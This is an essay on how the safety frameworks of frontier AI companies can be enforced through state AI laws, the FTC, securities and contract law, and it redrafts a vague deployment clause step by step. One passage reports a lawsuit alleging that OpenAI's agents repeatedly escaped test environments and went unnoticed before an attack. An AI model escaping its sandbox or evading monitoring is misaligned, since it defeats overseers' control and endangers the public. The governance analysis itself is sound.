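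Illinois's act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July, also requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. As in New York, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor will see records that the public can't, but will be comparing the company's conduct with the company's own text, so a company that promised "appropriate" safeguards and then called its safeguards appropriate should pass.

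### What California has done so far

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex gave California an early chance to enforce SB 53. A representative of the Attorney General's office told Nolan that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but could not confirm or deny any investigation. To win such a case, the state would first have had to persuade a court to adopt the stricter reading of OpenAI's disputed sentence.

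In September the Midas Project made an accusation that depends less on interpretation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it published for the law in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for any major model since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that these do not cover "loss of control", one of the four risks.

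Either OpenAI never assigned the missing tiers, and so did not do what its framework described, or it did assign them, and SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessments and their results when it released the model. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its other evaluations assessed the same risks under different names, but that argument is harder to make about loss of control. An outsider can check this by reading two public documents.

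California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public". OpenAI had given assurances of secure test environments and robust monitoring, but the state alleges that it missed signs of its agents escaping in the weeks before the attack and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". No court has ruled on the allegations.

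The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those older laws have practical advantages for the state. They allow the injunction Bonta is asking for, while SB 53 provides only a penalty for breaking a framework. Unfair competition penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count every misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The unfair competition law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it.

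Even an attorney general can struggle to get evidence. In late September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. But it admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Unlike a watchdog group, a state that sues can ask the court to order the company to hand over the rest.

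States without an AI safety law can still act under general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June, claiming that the company had falsely assured users its product was safe (Associated Press, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Its legal theory about broken and rewritten promises dates from a case involving children's reading lessons.

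Gateway Learning, which sold *Hooked on Phonics*, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote the policy to permit this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC alleged that breaking the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair. Gateway settled, agreeing to get customers' consent before applying such a change to data it already held and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

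In February 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that they could break the law by loosening their data practices through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. The warning applies only partly to safety promises. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back, whereas a subscriber can cancel when a company weakens its safety policy for future models. The closest equivalent is a company that keeps advertising a safeguard after secretly dropping it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would be a poor case for the FTC because the company announced it.

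The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. It normally presumes that express claims matter, but a company could argue that people subscribe to a chatbot for help with their work and have never heard of its danger thresholds. That argument is weaker if the company advertises its safety record to consumers.

Since 2025 the FTC has been less willing to restrict AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside an order from the previous administration against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews, partly on the grounds that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It has still pursued false claims about what products can do. In April 2025 it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when tests found it was 53% accurate on general writing. Neither case concerned a safety framework. For a first deception, the FTC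 can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company later disobeys it.

### What Anthropic owes its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so even investors who don't care about AI safety now have a financial reason to check what the company writes about it. Those who bought shares issued under the offering document can sue over a material misstatement in it without proving that Anthropic meant to mislead them. For later statements, including those in a Risk Report, investors have to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

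Most safety findings are opinions, such as "we believe the risk is low". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in an offering document that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and investors sued.

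Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still lead to liability in three ways. If Northfold went public and wrote "we believe our model cannot help a beginner make a weapon, because our filters screen every conversation", each would look like this:

- **The company does not believe it.** The Safety Officer has told colleagues that the model probably could help a beginner.
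- **The opinion contains a false fact.** The filters do not run on the platform that contractors use.
- **The company leaves out something about the basis for the opinion.** Nobody has tested the model, though a reasonable investor would assume that somebody had.

Kagan limited the third kind because investors know that an opinion usually involves weighing conflicting evidence, so a company does not have to disclose every doubt. In her example, it does not have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior colleagues. Northfold might therefore be allowed to leave out the evaluator's memo about single attempts if experienced staff had considered it and disagreed. Omitting the memo would be much riskier if nobody had read it, or if the outside reviewer had reached the opposite conclusion.

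A company that says "we believe" is therefore not liable just because its opinion was wrong, but it can be liable if it did no work to form that opinion. This rule is close to the process test in *Braganza*. The rule is useful for a safety framework because investors can sue over how the company formed its opinion, but they need specific facts when they file. The Supreme Court sent the Omnicare case back to the lower courts to consider whether the investors had any, such as an alleged warning from a lawyer about one of the contracts.

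A warning can also mislead. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that users' data might be misused when it already had been. Anthropic's lawyers may have had such cases in mind when the company amended its offering document to add that it had already been late to notice an acceleration.

General assurances carry much less legal risk for a company. Cigna, a health insurer, told investors that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements", and its code of ethics stressed the importance of compliance. In 2016 the government barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious failures, and its share price fell. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit rejected the investors' suit. It called the code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery, meaning vague self-praise that no sensible investor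 would rely on.

The same court had treated JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, differently in 2014. The company had described its pollution equipment and the teams that monitored waste around the clock, but did not disclose that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let the investors' lawsuit proceed because the details would reassure a reader that the system basically worked. Northfold would be in Cigna's position if it wrote "we take safety extremely seriously", but in JinkoSolar's if it wrote "staff monitor every test at all hours".

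A bigger limitation of securities law is that it compensates investors for losses. If Anthropic's shares rose after it skipped a promised safeguard and released a model early, shareholders would have nothing to claim, even if the public was in more danger. A lawsuit becomes likely only after the broken commitment becomes public and the share price drops.

### Contract claims by outsiders

A member of the public usually can't enforce a framework as a contract because there was no exchange. A rule called promissory estoppel sometimes allows American courts to enforce a promise without an exchange. Under Section 90 of the Restatement, the rule applies when the speaker should have expected someone to rely on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice.

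Dan Cohen, who worked on a political campaign in Minnesota, gave reporters damaging court records about an opponent after they promised to keep his name secret. Their editors published his name anyway, and he lost his job the same day. In 1992 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his $200,000 award for the broken promise in *Cohen v. Cowles Media*.

The people with the best chance of winning a legal claim against an AI company are those who made a major life decision because of a commitment. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job to join Anthropic because it had promised to pause if it could not make its models safe. The researcher would have to show that the promise was clear. Anthropic would cite its exception for competitors' conduct and its power to amend the policy, and question whether it was reasonable to rely on the promise. Even if the researcher won, the court would probably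 award lost salary rather than order a pause.

Third parties can also sue on a contract, but only if it was meant to give them that right. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had taken government money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. They did not provide the jobs, and the residents sued. California's Supreme Court dismissed the claim because the contracts were meant to benefit the public, not to give each resident a right to collect damages.

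The same problem would arise with OpenAI's promises to the state of California. In October 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta ended his investigation of the company's restructuring after obtaining concessions. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among them that "safety will be prioritized". Unlike a published framework, these concessions were made to a named official who bargained for them. But the public would probably be in the same position as the residents, and "prioritized" does not specify how much safety OpenAI owes.

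Large customers are better placed to act. The hospitals that bought Northfold's model could attach a dated copy of Northfold's framework to their contracts. Northfold could then change the framework for everyone else but not for them, and a court could examine how it used its discretion. The hospitals would need to negotiate for this, because a supplier's standard terms usually exclude promises made elsewhere and cap damages. They should also ask for the right to leave with a refund, because a hospital could rarely prove that a skipped safety test had cost it money.

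### Why vague promises are safer for the company

Workado and JinkoSolar got into trouble over specific statements. Workado's was a number, and JinkoSolar's was a description of what its staff did. Cigna, which had promised nothing definite, won its case. If Gateway had started with its later, looser privacy policy, the FTC would have had no broken promise to act on. OpenAI could similarly avoid another dispute about its risk tiers by removing them.

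Vague wording protects a company less under contract law than under deception law. A court will work out what a contract phrase such as Falstaff's "best efforts" requires, but the vaguer a statement is, the harder it is to show in a deception case that anyone could reasonably have relied on it. Silence is safer still, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over one that makes another statement misleading.

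SB 53 gives companies a financial reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose Northfold has a one-in-five chance of missing its target of 5,000 hours of attacks on its safeguards, and the fine would be the full $1 million. Committing to that number has an expected cost of $200,000, compared with almost nothing for writing "a significant effort" instead. A careful lawyer would advise deleting the number, even if everyone at Northfold intended to meet it. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project on "how low the floor SB 53 sets", and a company can lower that floor further by making its commitments less specific.

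One answer is to charge much less for a failure that the company reports promptly. If Northfold faced $50,000 for a shortfall it disclosed within 30 days and $1 million for one it hid, the expected cost of its number would fall to $10,000, provided it always reported. SB 53 already bases penalties on severity, so the Attorney General could announce such a policy without new legislation. Securities law similarly protects companies from liability for missed forecasts if they gave meaningful warnings. That protection does not cover initial public offerings, but it could cover dated safety goals that Anthropic publishes now. A rich company might treat the small penalty as the price of ignoring its promises, so repeated shortfalls should cost more.

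Regulators could also penalise vague commitments. Under SB 53, a company can owe a penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document", and a compliant framework has to describe how the company defines its thresholds. The Attorney General could argue that "we will act appropriately" does not meet that requirement. New York requires detail, which makes the argument easier, and its new office could write rules on what counts as detail. But officials would have to judge how much detail is enough, and companies could comply by making specific promises about things that hardly matter.

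The European Union relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories still choose their own risk thresholds, but they have to justify them and give the EU's AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act. A vague framework therefore protects a company less, because its legal duty comes from the act. The drawback is that officials have to keep the code up to date as models change.

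*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI called for the state's SB 53 to require stronger security and monitoring of models during training and testing. A common minimum would remove the advantage of promising less than a rival. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the expense of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the rules might be needed anyway. SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most of those competitors.

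Illinois could make its audits more useful by having the auditor also publish a list of the commitments it could not test because their wording gave it nothing to measure. This would expose a company's vague commitments to public criticism every year, without any official having to decide how precise a safety policy should be.

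## A discretionary commitment redrafted step by step

An auditor would find very little to test in this clause, which is invented but typical:

> We will delay deployment if we determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, will use reasonable efforts to reduce that risk, and may update this policy.

A company can comply with this clause by never making a determination, and it can rewrite the clause just before a release. Some real policies are no firmer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies' policies as of March 2025. All twelve provided for updates, but only eight set conditions for halting deployment.

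Suppose Northfold has published this clause and now wants to tighten it, one defect at a time.

### Saying what the power is for

Northfold could weigh the risk of harm against the risk of losing customers and honestly conclude that the overall risk was acceptable. So it should first state a narrow purpose and list what the decision-maker must consider, as *Wastech* and *Braganza* suggest.

"Deployment" needs a definition too. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for an American federal law by the advocacy group ARI, counts a company's own use of a model as deployment, because a model can become dangerous inside the company before any customer sees it.

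### Who has to prove what

Next, Northfold replaces "unacceptable risk" with something it can measure. It recruits volunteers with no scientific training and gives them harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the main steps of making a biological weapon. Half use the model and half use only the internet. Northfold will treat the risk as unacceptable if volunteers with the model succeed at least twice as often as those without it. Companies sometimes publish such figures, but they can also remove them. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research once gave a doubling of progress as an example, and Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of its framework has only "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

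The trial gives an estimate of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.6. There is a 5% chance that the true figure is below that range and a 5% chance that it is above it. If the uncertainty follows a normal bell curve above the estimate, the chance that the true figure is 2.0 or more is about 40%. Whether Northfold must delay depends on who has to prove what:

| Rule | Figure to compare with 2.0 | Result |
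|---|---|---|
| Delay only if the trial proves that the model is over the threshold | 1.5, the bottom of the range | Deploy |
| Delay if the model is more likely than not over the threshold | 1.9, the estimate | Deploy |
| Delay unless the trial proves that the model is under the threshold | 2.6, the top of the range | Delay |

The original clause lets Northfold use the most lenient of these rules without telling anyone. Under the strictest, the model is presumed dangerous unless Northfold shows otherwise.

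The burden of proof also determines who benefits from weak evidence. If Northfold tested a quarter as many volunteers, the range would be about twice as wide, roughly 1.1 to 3.3. The lenient rule gives Northfold a reason to test badly, because a poor trial makes it even harder to prove that the model is dangerous. The presumption removes that reason, because a poor trial makes it harder for Northfold to deploy.

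If the estimate stayed at 1.9, Northfold would need about fifty times as many volunteers to bring the top of the range below 2.0, so it would do better to improve its filters and repeat the trial. If the new estimate was 1.3, with a range from 1.0 to 1.8, Northfold could deploy.

Either rule can give the wrong result. In a trial of this size, a model with a true figure of 1.6 would probably fail the strict rule, and one with a true figure of 2.4 would probably pass the lenient rule. For a weapon that could kill millions of people, an unnecessary delay is the less harmful mistake. Companies that find the statistics awkward can use a safety buffer, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as existing practice. They set a test that shows a model is still some distance from the threshold, and act when a model no longer passes it.

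### The decider, the effort and the reasons

"We determine" doesn't identify who must decide. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but Stelling and colleagues report that it now refers to an "appropriate governance function". Northfold should name its Safety Officer as the decision-maker and set a deadline of 14 days after the trial. If the officer misses the deadline, the model stays undeployed. Northfold should keep the officer's bonus independent of the launch, since *Glenn* treats a conflict of interest as a reason to trust a decision less.

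The redraft replaces "reasonable efforts" with a ratio of staff hours, an inward-facing yardstick like the one in the Johnson & Johnson case. The effort promise matters less than in the original clause, because Northfold can't deploy until the risk falls and so already wants to reduce it. The promise still matters if Northfold shelves the model and moves everyone to its successor, because the shelved model would remain on its servers, where somebody could steal it.

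Following *Chenery*, the officer must also write dated reasons, including a result that would reverse the decision.

### The reviewer, amendments and consequences

In *Boardwalk*, the side that wanted a favourable opinion chose the lawyers who wrote it. Two proposals for federal law are meant to prevent this. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer picks one accredited verifier for each type of risk and the government assigns another. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes are high. The aim is to stop "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the least demanding evaluator.

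Northfold has no agency to do this, but it can borrow a method from arbitration. When two sides can't agree on an arbitrator, they often let an outside body appoint one. Northfold can nominate three reviewers and let an outside body choose one or reject all three.

Northfold promises to give advance notice of amendments and to exempt models already in training, as *Halliburton* suggests. The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) already agreed to publish their reasons when their approach changes, but they can do so after the change. ARI goes further than Northfold. Its regulator could relax a technical rule as safety methods improve, but could never lower the public's safety margin. A company could not easily make that promise alone, because an outsider would have to judge whether the margin had fallen.

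The original clause sets no consequence for a breach. One remedy in Anthropic's proposal is a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and Northfold can impose the same ban on itself. It can also put the clause in its customer contracts, with a right to a refund, so that customers can sue over a breach.

### The final text

> 1. This clause exists only to prevent severe harm. A competitor's plans are not a reason to deploy. "Deploy" includes general use inside our company.
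>
> 2. Before we deploy a new model, we will run a trial of how much it helps beginners with tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon. We will presume that the risk is unacceptable unless the trial shows, with 95% confidence, that beginners with the model succeed less than 2.0 times as often as beginners without it. We will announce every trial before it starts and publish every result.
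>
> 3. Within 14 days of the result, our Safety Officer will decide whether the evidence meets this test. The officer must consider the known weaknesses of the trial and every written objection from staff. We will deploy the model only if the officer decides that the evidence meets the test.
>
> 4. While a model fails the test, we will spend at least half as many staff hours on reducing its risk as we spend on improving our models' performance. We will log the hours and publish the totals.
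>
> 5. The officer will sign and date the reasons for each decision, answer each objection, and name a result that would reverse the decision. We will publish this record before we deploy the model, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
>
> 6. We will nominate three outside reviewers, and an independent appointing body will choose one or reject all three. The reviewer will have 30 days with all the evidence and may publish any conclusion. If the reviewer disagrees with a decision to deploy, we will wait another 30 days and publish our answer before deploying.
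>
> 7. We may change this clause. A change that weakens it takes effect 30 days after we publish the change and our reasons, and does not apply to any model whose training has begun.
>
> 8. If we break this clause, we will disclose the breach within 30 days of discovering it. We will withdraw any model we deployed in breach, and deploy no new model until we have corrected the breach. Customers may cancel and receive a refund.

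The redraft is more than ten times as long as the original, and it still leaves much to Northfold's judgement. Somebody has to decide whether the volunteers' tasks resemble a real attack, and the officer can reject a trial that met the written criteria.

### Three companies under both clauses

Suppose three companies each have a model with a true figure of exactly 2.0, so none of them should deploy its model. Alder is honest but mistaken, Birch is careless, and Cedar is evasive.

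Alder runs a careful trial but gives its volunteers only two days, when a real attacker might work for months. It gets an estimate of 1.3, with a range from 1.0 to 1.7. Under the original clause, Alder honestly determines that the risk is acceptable and deploys the model, and outsiders see only that it was released. Alder can also deploy under the new clause, because it has followed every rule. But a biologist who reads the published method can object that two days is too short, and another laboratory can repeat the trial over a longer period. An error shared by Alder, its reviewer and everyone else would still go unnoticed.

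Birch gets the 1.9 result. Its Safety Officer sees that 1.9 is below 2.0, ignores a memo about the range, and approves the model. The officer believes the model is safe, so Birch has kept the original clause. Under the new clause, anyone who can read the published range can see that its top is 2.6 and that Birch has broken its promise. Publishing no range would also be a breach. Carelessness inside the trial is harder to catch. If staff recorded some volunteers' successes as failures, only someone with the raw data could find out.

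Cedar's leaders suspect that their model is dangerous. Under the original clause, they avoid making a determination. Under the new one, they need a passing trial, and if the true figure is 2.0, each trial has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If Cedar secretly runs fourteen trials and publishes the best, it has about a 51% chance of getting at least one pass. This is why the clause requires companies to announce trials in advance, much as medical researchers register clinical trials.

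Cedar would then have to hide the other thirteen trials, and an employee who knew about them could expose a plain lie. But Cedar could still choose tasks that the model is bad at, recruit volunteers who don't try, or discuss its real reasons by phone. An outsider could criticise the tasks but would struggle to prove why Cedar had chosen them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. He recommends internal auditors, who could find unannounced trials in the company's own records. But few companies promise them, and Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies 0% for internal audit.

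### The drafting forms compared

| Form | What discretion remains | What evidence it creates | Who can see it | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If we determine" | Whether, when and how to decide | None until the company decides | Nobody outside | Never decide |
| Purpose and listed considerations | How to weigh them | A list to compare with the reasons | Anyone | Mention each item without thinking about it |
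| Presumption with a number | How to design the trial | An estimate and a range | Anyone, once published | Choose unrealistic tasks |
| Named decider and deadline | The judgement itself | A dated decision, or a missed deadline | Anyone, if the company publishes the date | Appoint someone compliant |
| Effort ratio | How staff use the hours | A log | The reviewer; the public sees totals | Relabel other work as safety work |
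| Dated reasons | Which reasons to give | A record to compare with later events | Anyone, apart from redactions | Write reasons that would fit any model |
| Reviewer appointed from outside | Whether to follow the advice | An independent conclusion | Anyone; only the reviewer sees all the evidence | Nominate three weak candidates |
| Notice before amendment | What to change | The change and the reasons | Anyone | Call a weaker rule a clarification |
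| Stated consequence | Whether to admit a breach | A disclosure, withdrawal or refund | Customers and the public | Deny the breach |

The forms work better together because one often exposes attempts to evade another. For example, a reviewer can criticise unrealistic tasks, and outsiders can compare a compliant officer's reasons with the published range. But if a company adopts only the form that is easiest to evade, its policy looks strict without constraining it much.

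### What the new clause would cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a trial takes six weeks, the officer and the reviewer can bring the total to 86 days, or 116 if the reviewer disagrees. Small updates would need an exemption, with "small" defined precisely enough that the company couldn't apply it to larger ones.

The published proposals disagree about what should happen when a review runs late. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could deploy without penalty, so the plan in effect presumes that a model is safe to release when testing isn't finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a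 critique of OpenAI's plan, points out that the requirement therefore binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

ARI would instead halt development or deployment while anyone with authority disputes whether a safeguard is adequate. This protects the public better, but a stubborn examiner could hold up a safe model for months. OpenAI's deadline gives a company a reason to answer the examiner's questions slowly. Pausing the deadline whenever the examiner is waiting for an answer from the company would remove most of that incentive.

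Reviewers are also scarce. Both Anthropic and ARI accept that there is no mature market for independent evaluation. ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first, and would later pay private verifiers from a common fund so that no verifier depended on one client. GovAI suggests that companies could help by committing to use new reviewers, which would show them there is demand for their work.

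Publishing Northfold's range of 1.5 to 2.6 would be of little use to a competitor, but publishing the detailed tasks might help an attacker. Anthropic proposes that companies redact only what they must and note the nature of each redaction, and that evaluators publish any disagreement with the company's main claims. For automated AI research, ARI relies more on confidential reports to the government, filed every quarter and within four business days of a major change. Those reports would protect trade secrets better, but the public would see only summaries and would have to trust officials.

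Officials can abuse discretion too. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants clear rules instead. One option in Anthropic's proposal would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, not on its own view of the risk. That would make officials easier to check, but they might be unable to act if they saw a danger that every evaluator had missed.

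The final drawback is that fewer companies may be willing to promise anything. If only Northfold adopts the new clause, rivals with the old one can release their models three months earlier. When one company retreats from its promises, others can also follow, because many modelled their policies on Anthropic's, as GovAI notes. The strong promises that remain may come from companies that don't expect to have to keep them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of 65 criteria, and suggested this might be partly because those companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

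A law would place the same burden on rivals. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes common thresholds that trigger fixed actions, instead of promises that a company "may pause". He compares this approach to American bank stress tests. Banks designed their own disaster scenarios before the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve later set them, and banks calculated the effects with their own models. If a regulator similarly chose the volunteers' tasks, Cedar could not pick easy ones, though it could still prepare its model for the tests. Ayobami also warns that companies might move to countries with looser rules.

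The leading companies say they want such a law. OpenAI has written that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and Amodei has called for mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Until a law passes, most of these terms bind an American company only if it chooses to adopt them.

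### What suits a small developer

The proposed federal laws would exempt most small developers. ARI's proposal would cover only companies that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Anthropic's proposal sets a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, but also requires more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending.

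A ten-person company that wants to make a checkable promise anyway should start with the cheap forms. Naming the decider, giving notice of changes and writing reasons all cost very little. A human trial would probably be too expensive, so the company could use a public test that others have already built. METR noted that the policy of Magic, a small developer of coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. For effort, a ratio works better than a minimum number of hours, since 3,000 hours would occupy the whole staff for nearly two months. A full outside review is probably out of reach too, but a specialist could read one set of results in a day. The company could write:

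> Our founder decides whether to release each model. If a model scores above 30% on the public test named here, we will not release it until an outside specialist has read the results and published an opinion. We will publish every score and our reasons on the day of release. We will give 30 days' notice before weakening this promise.

The founder has an interest in releasing the model, but so does everyone in a company this small, and it is better to say so than to invent a committee. The public test is a bigger weakness, because a model may have been trained on the answers and a score that meant danger last year may mean little now. The company should review the test every six months and publish its reasons for keeping or replacing it.
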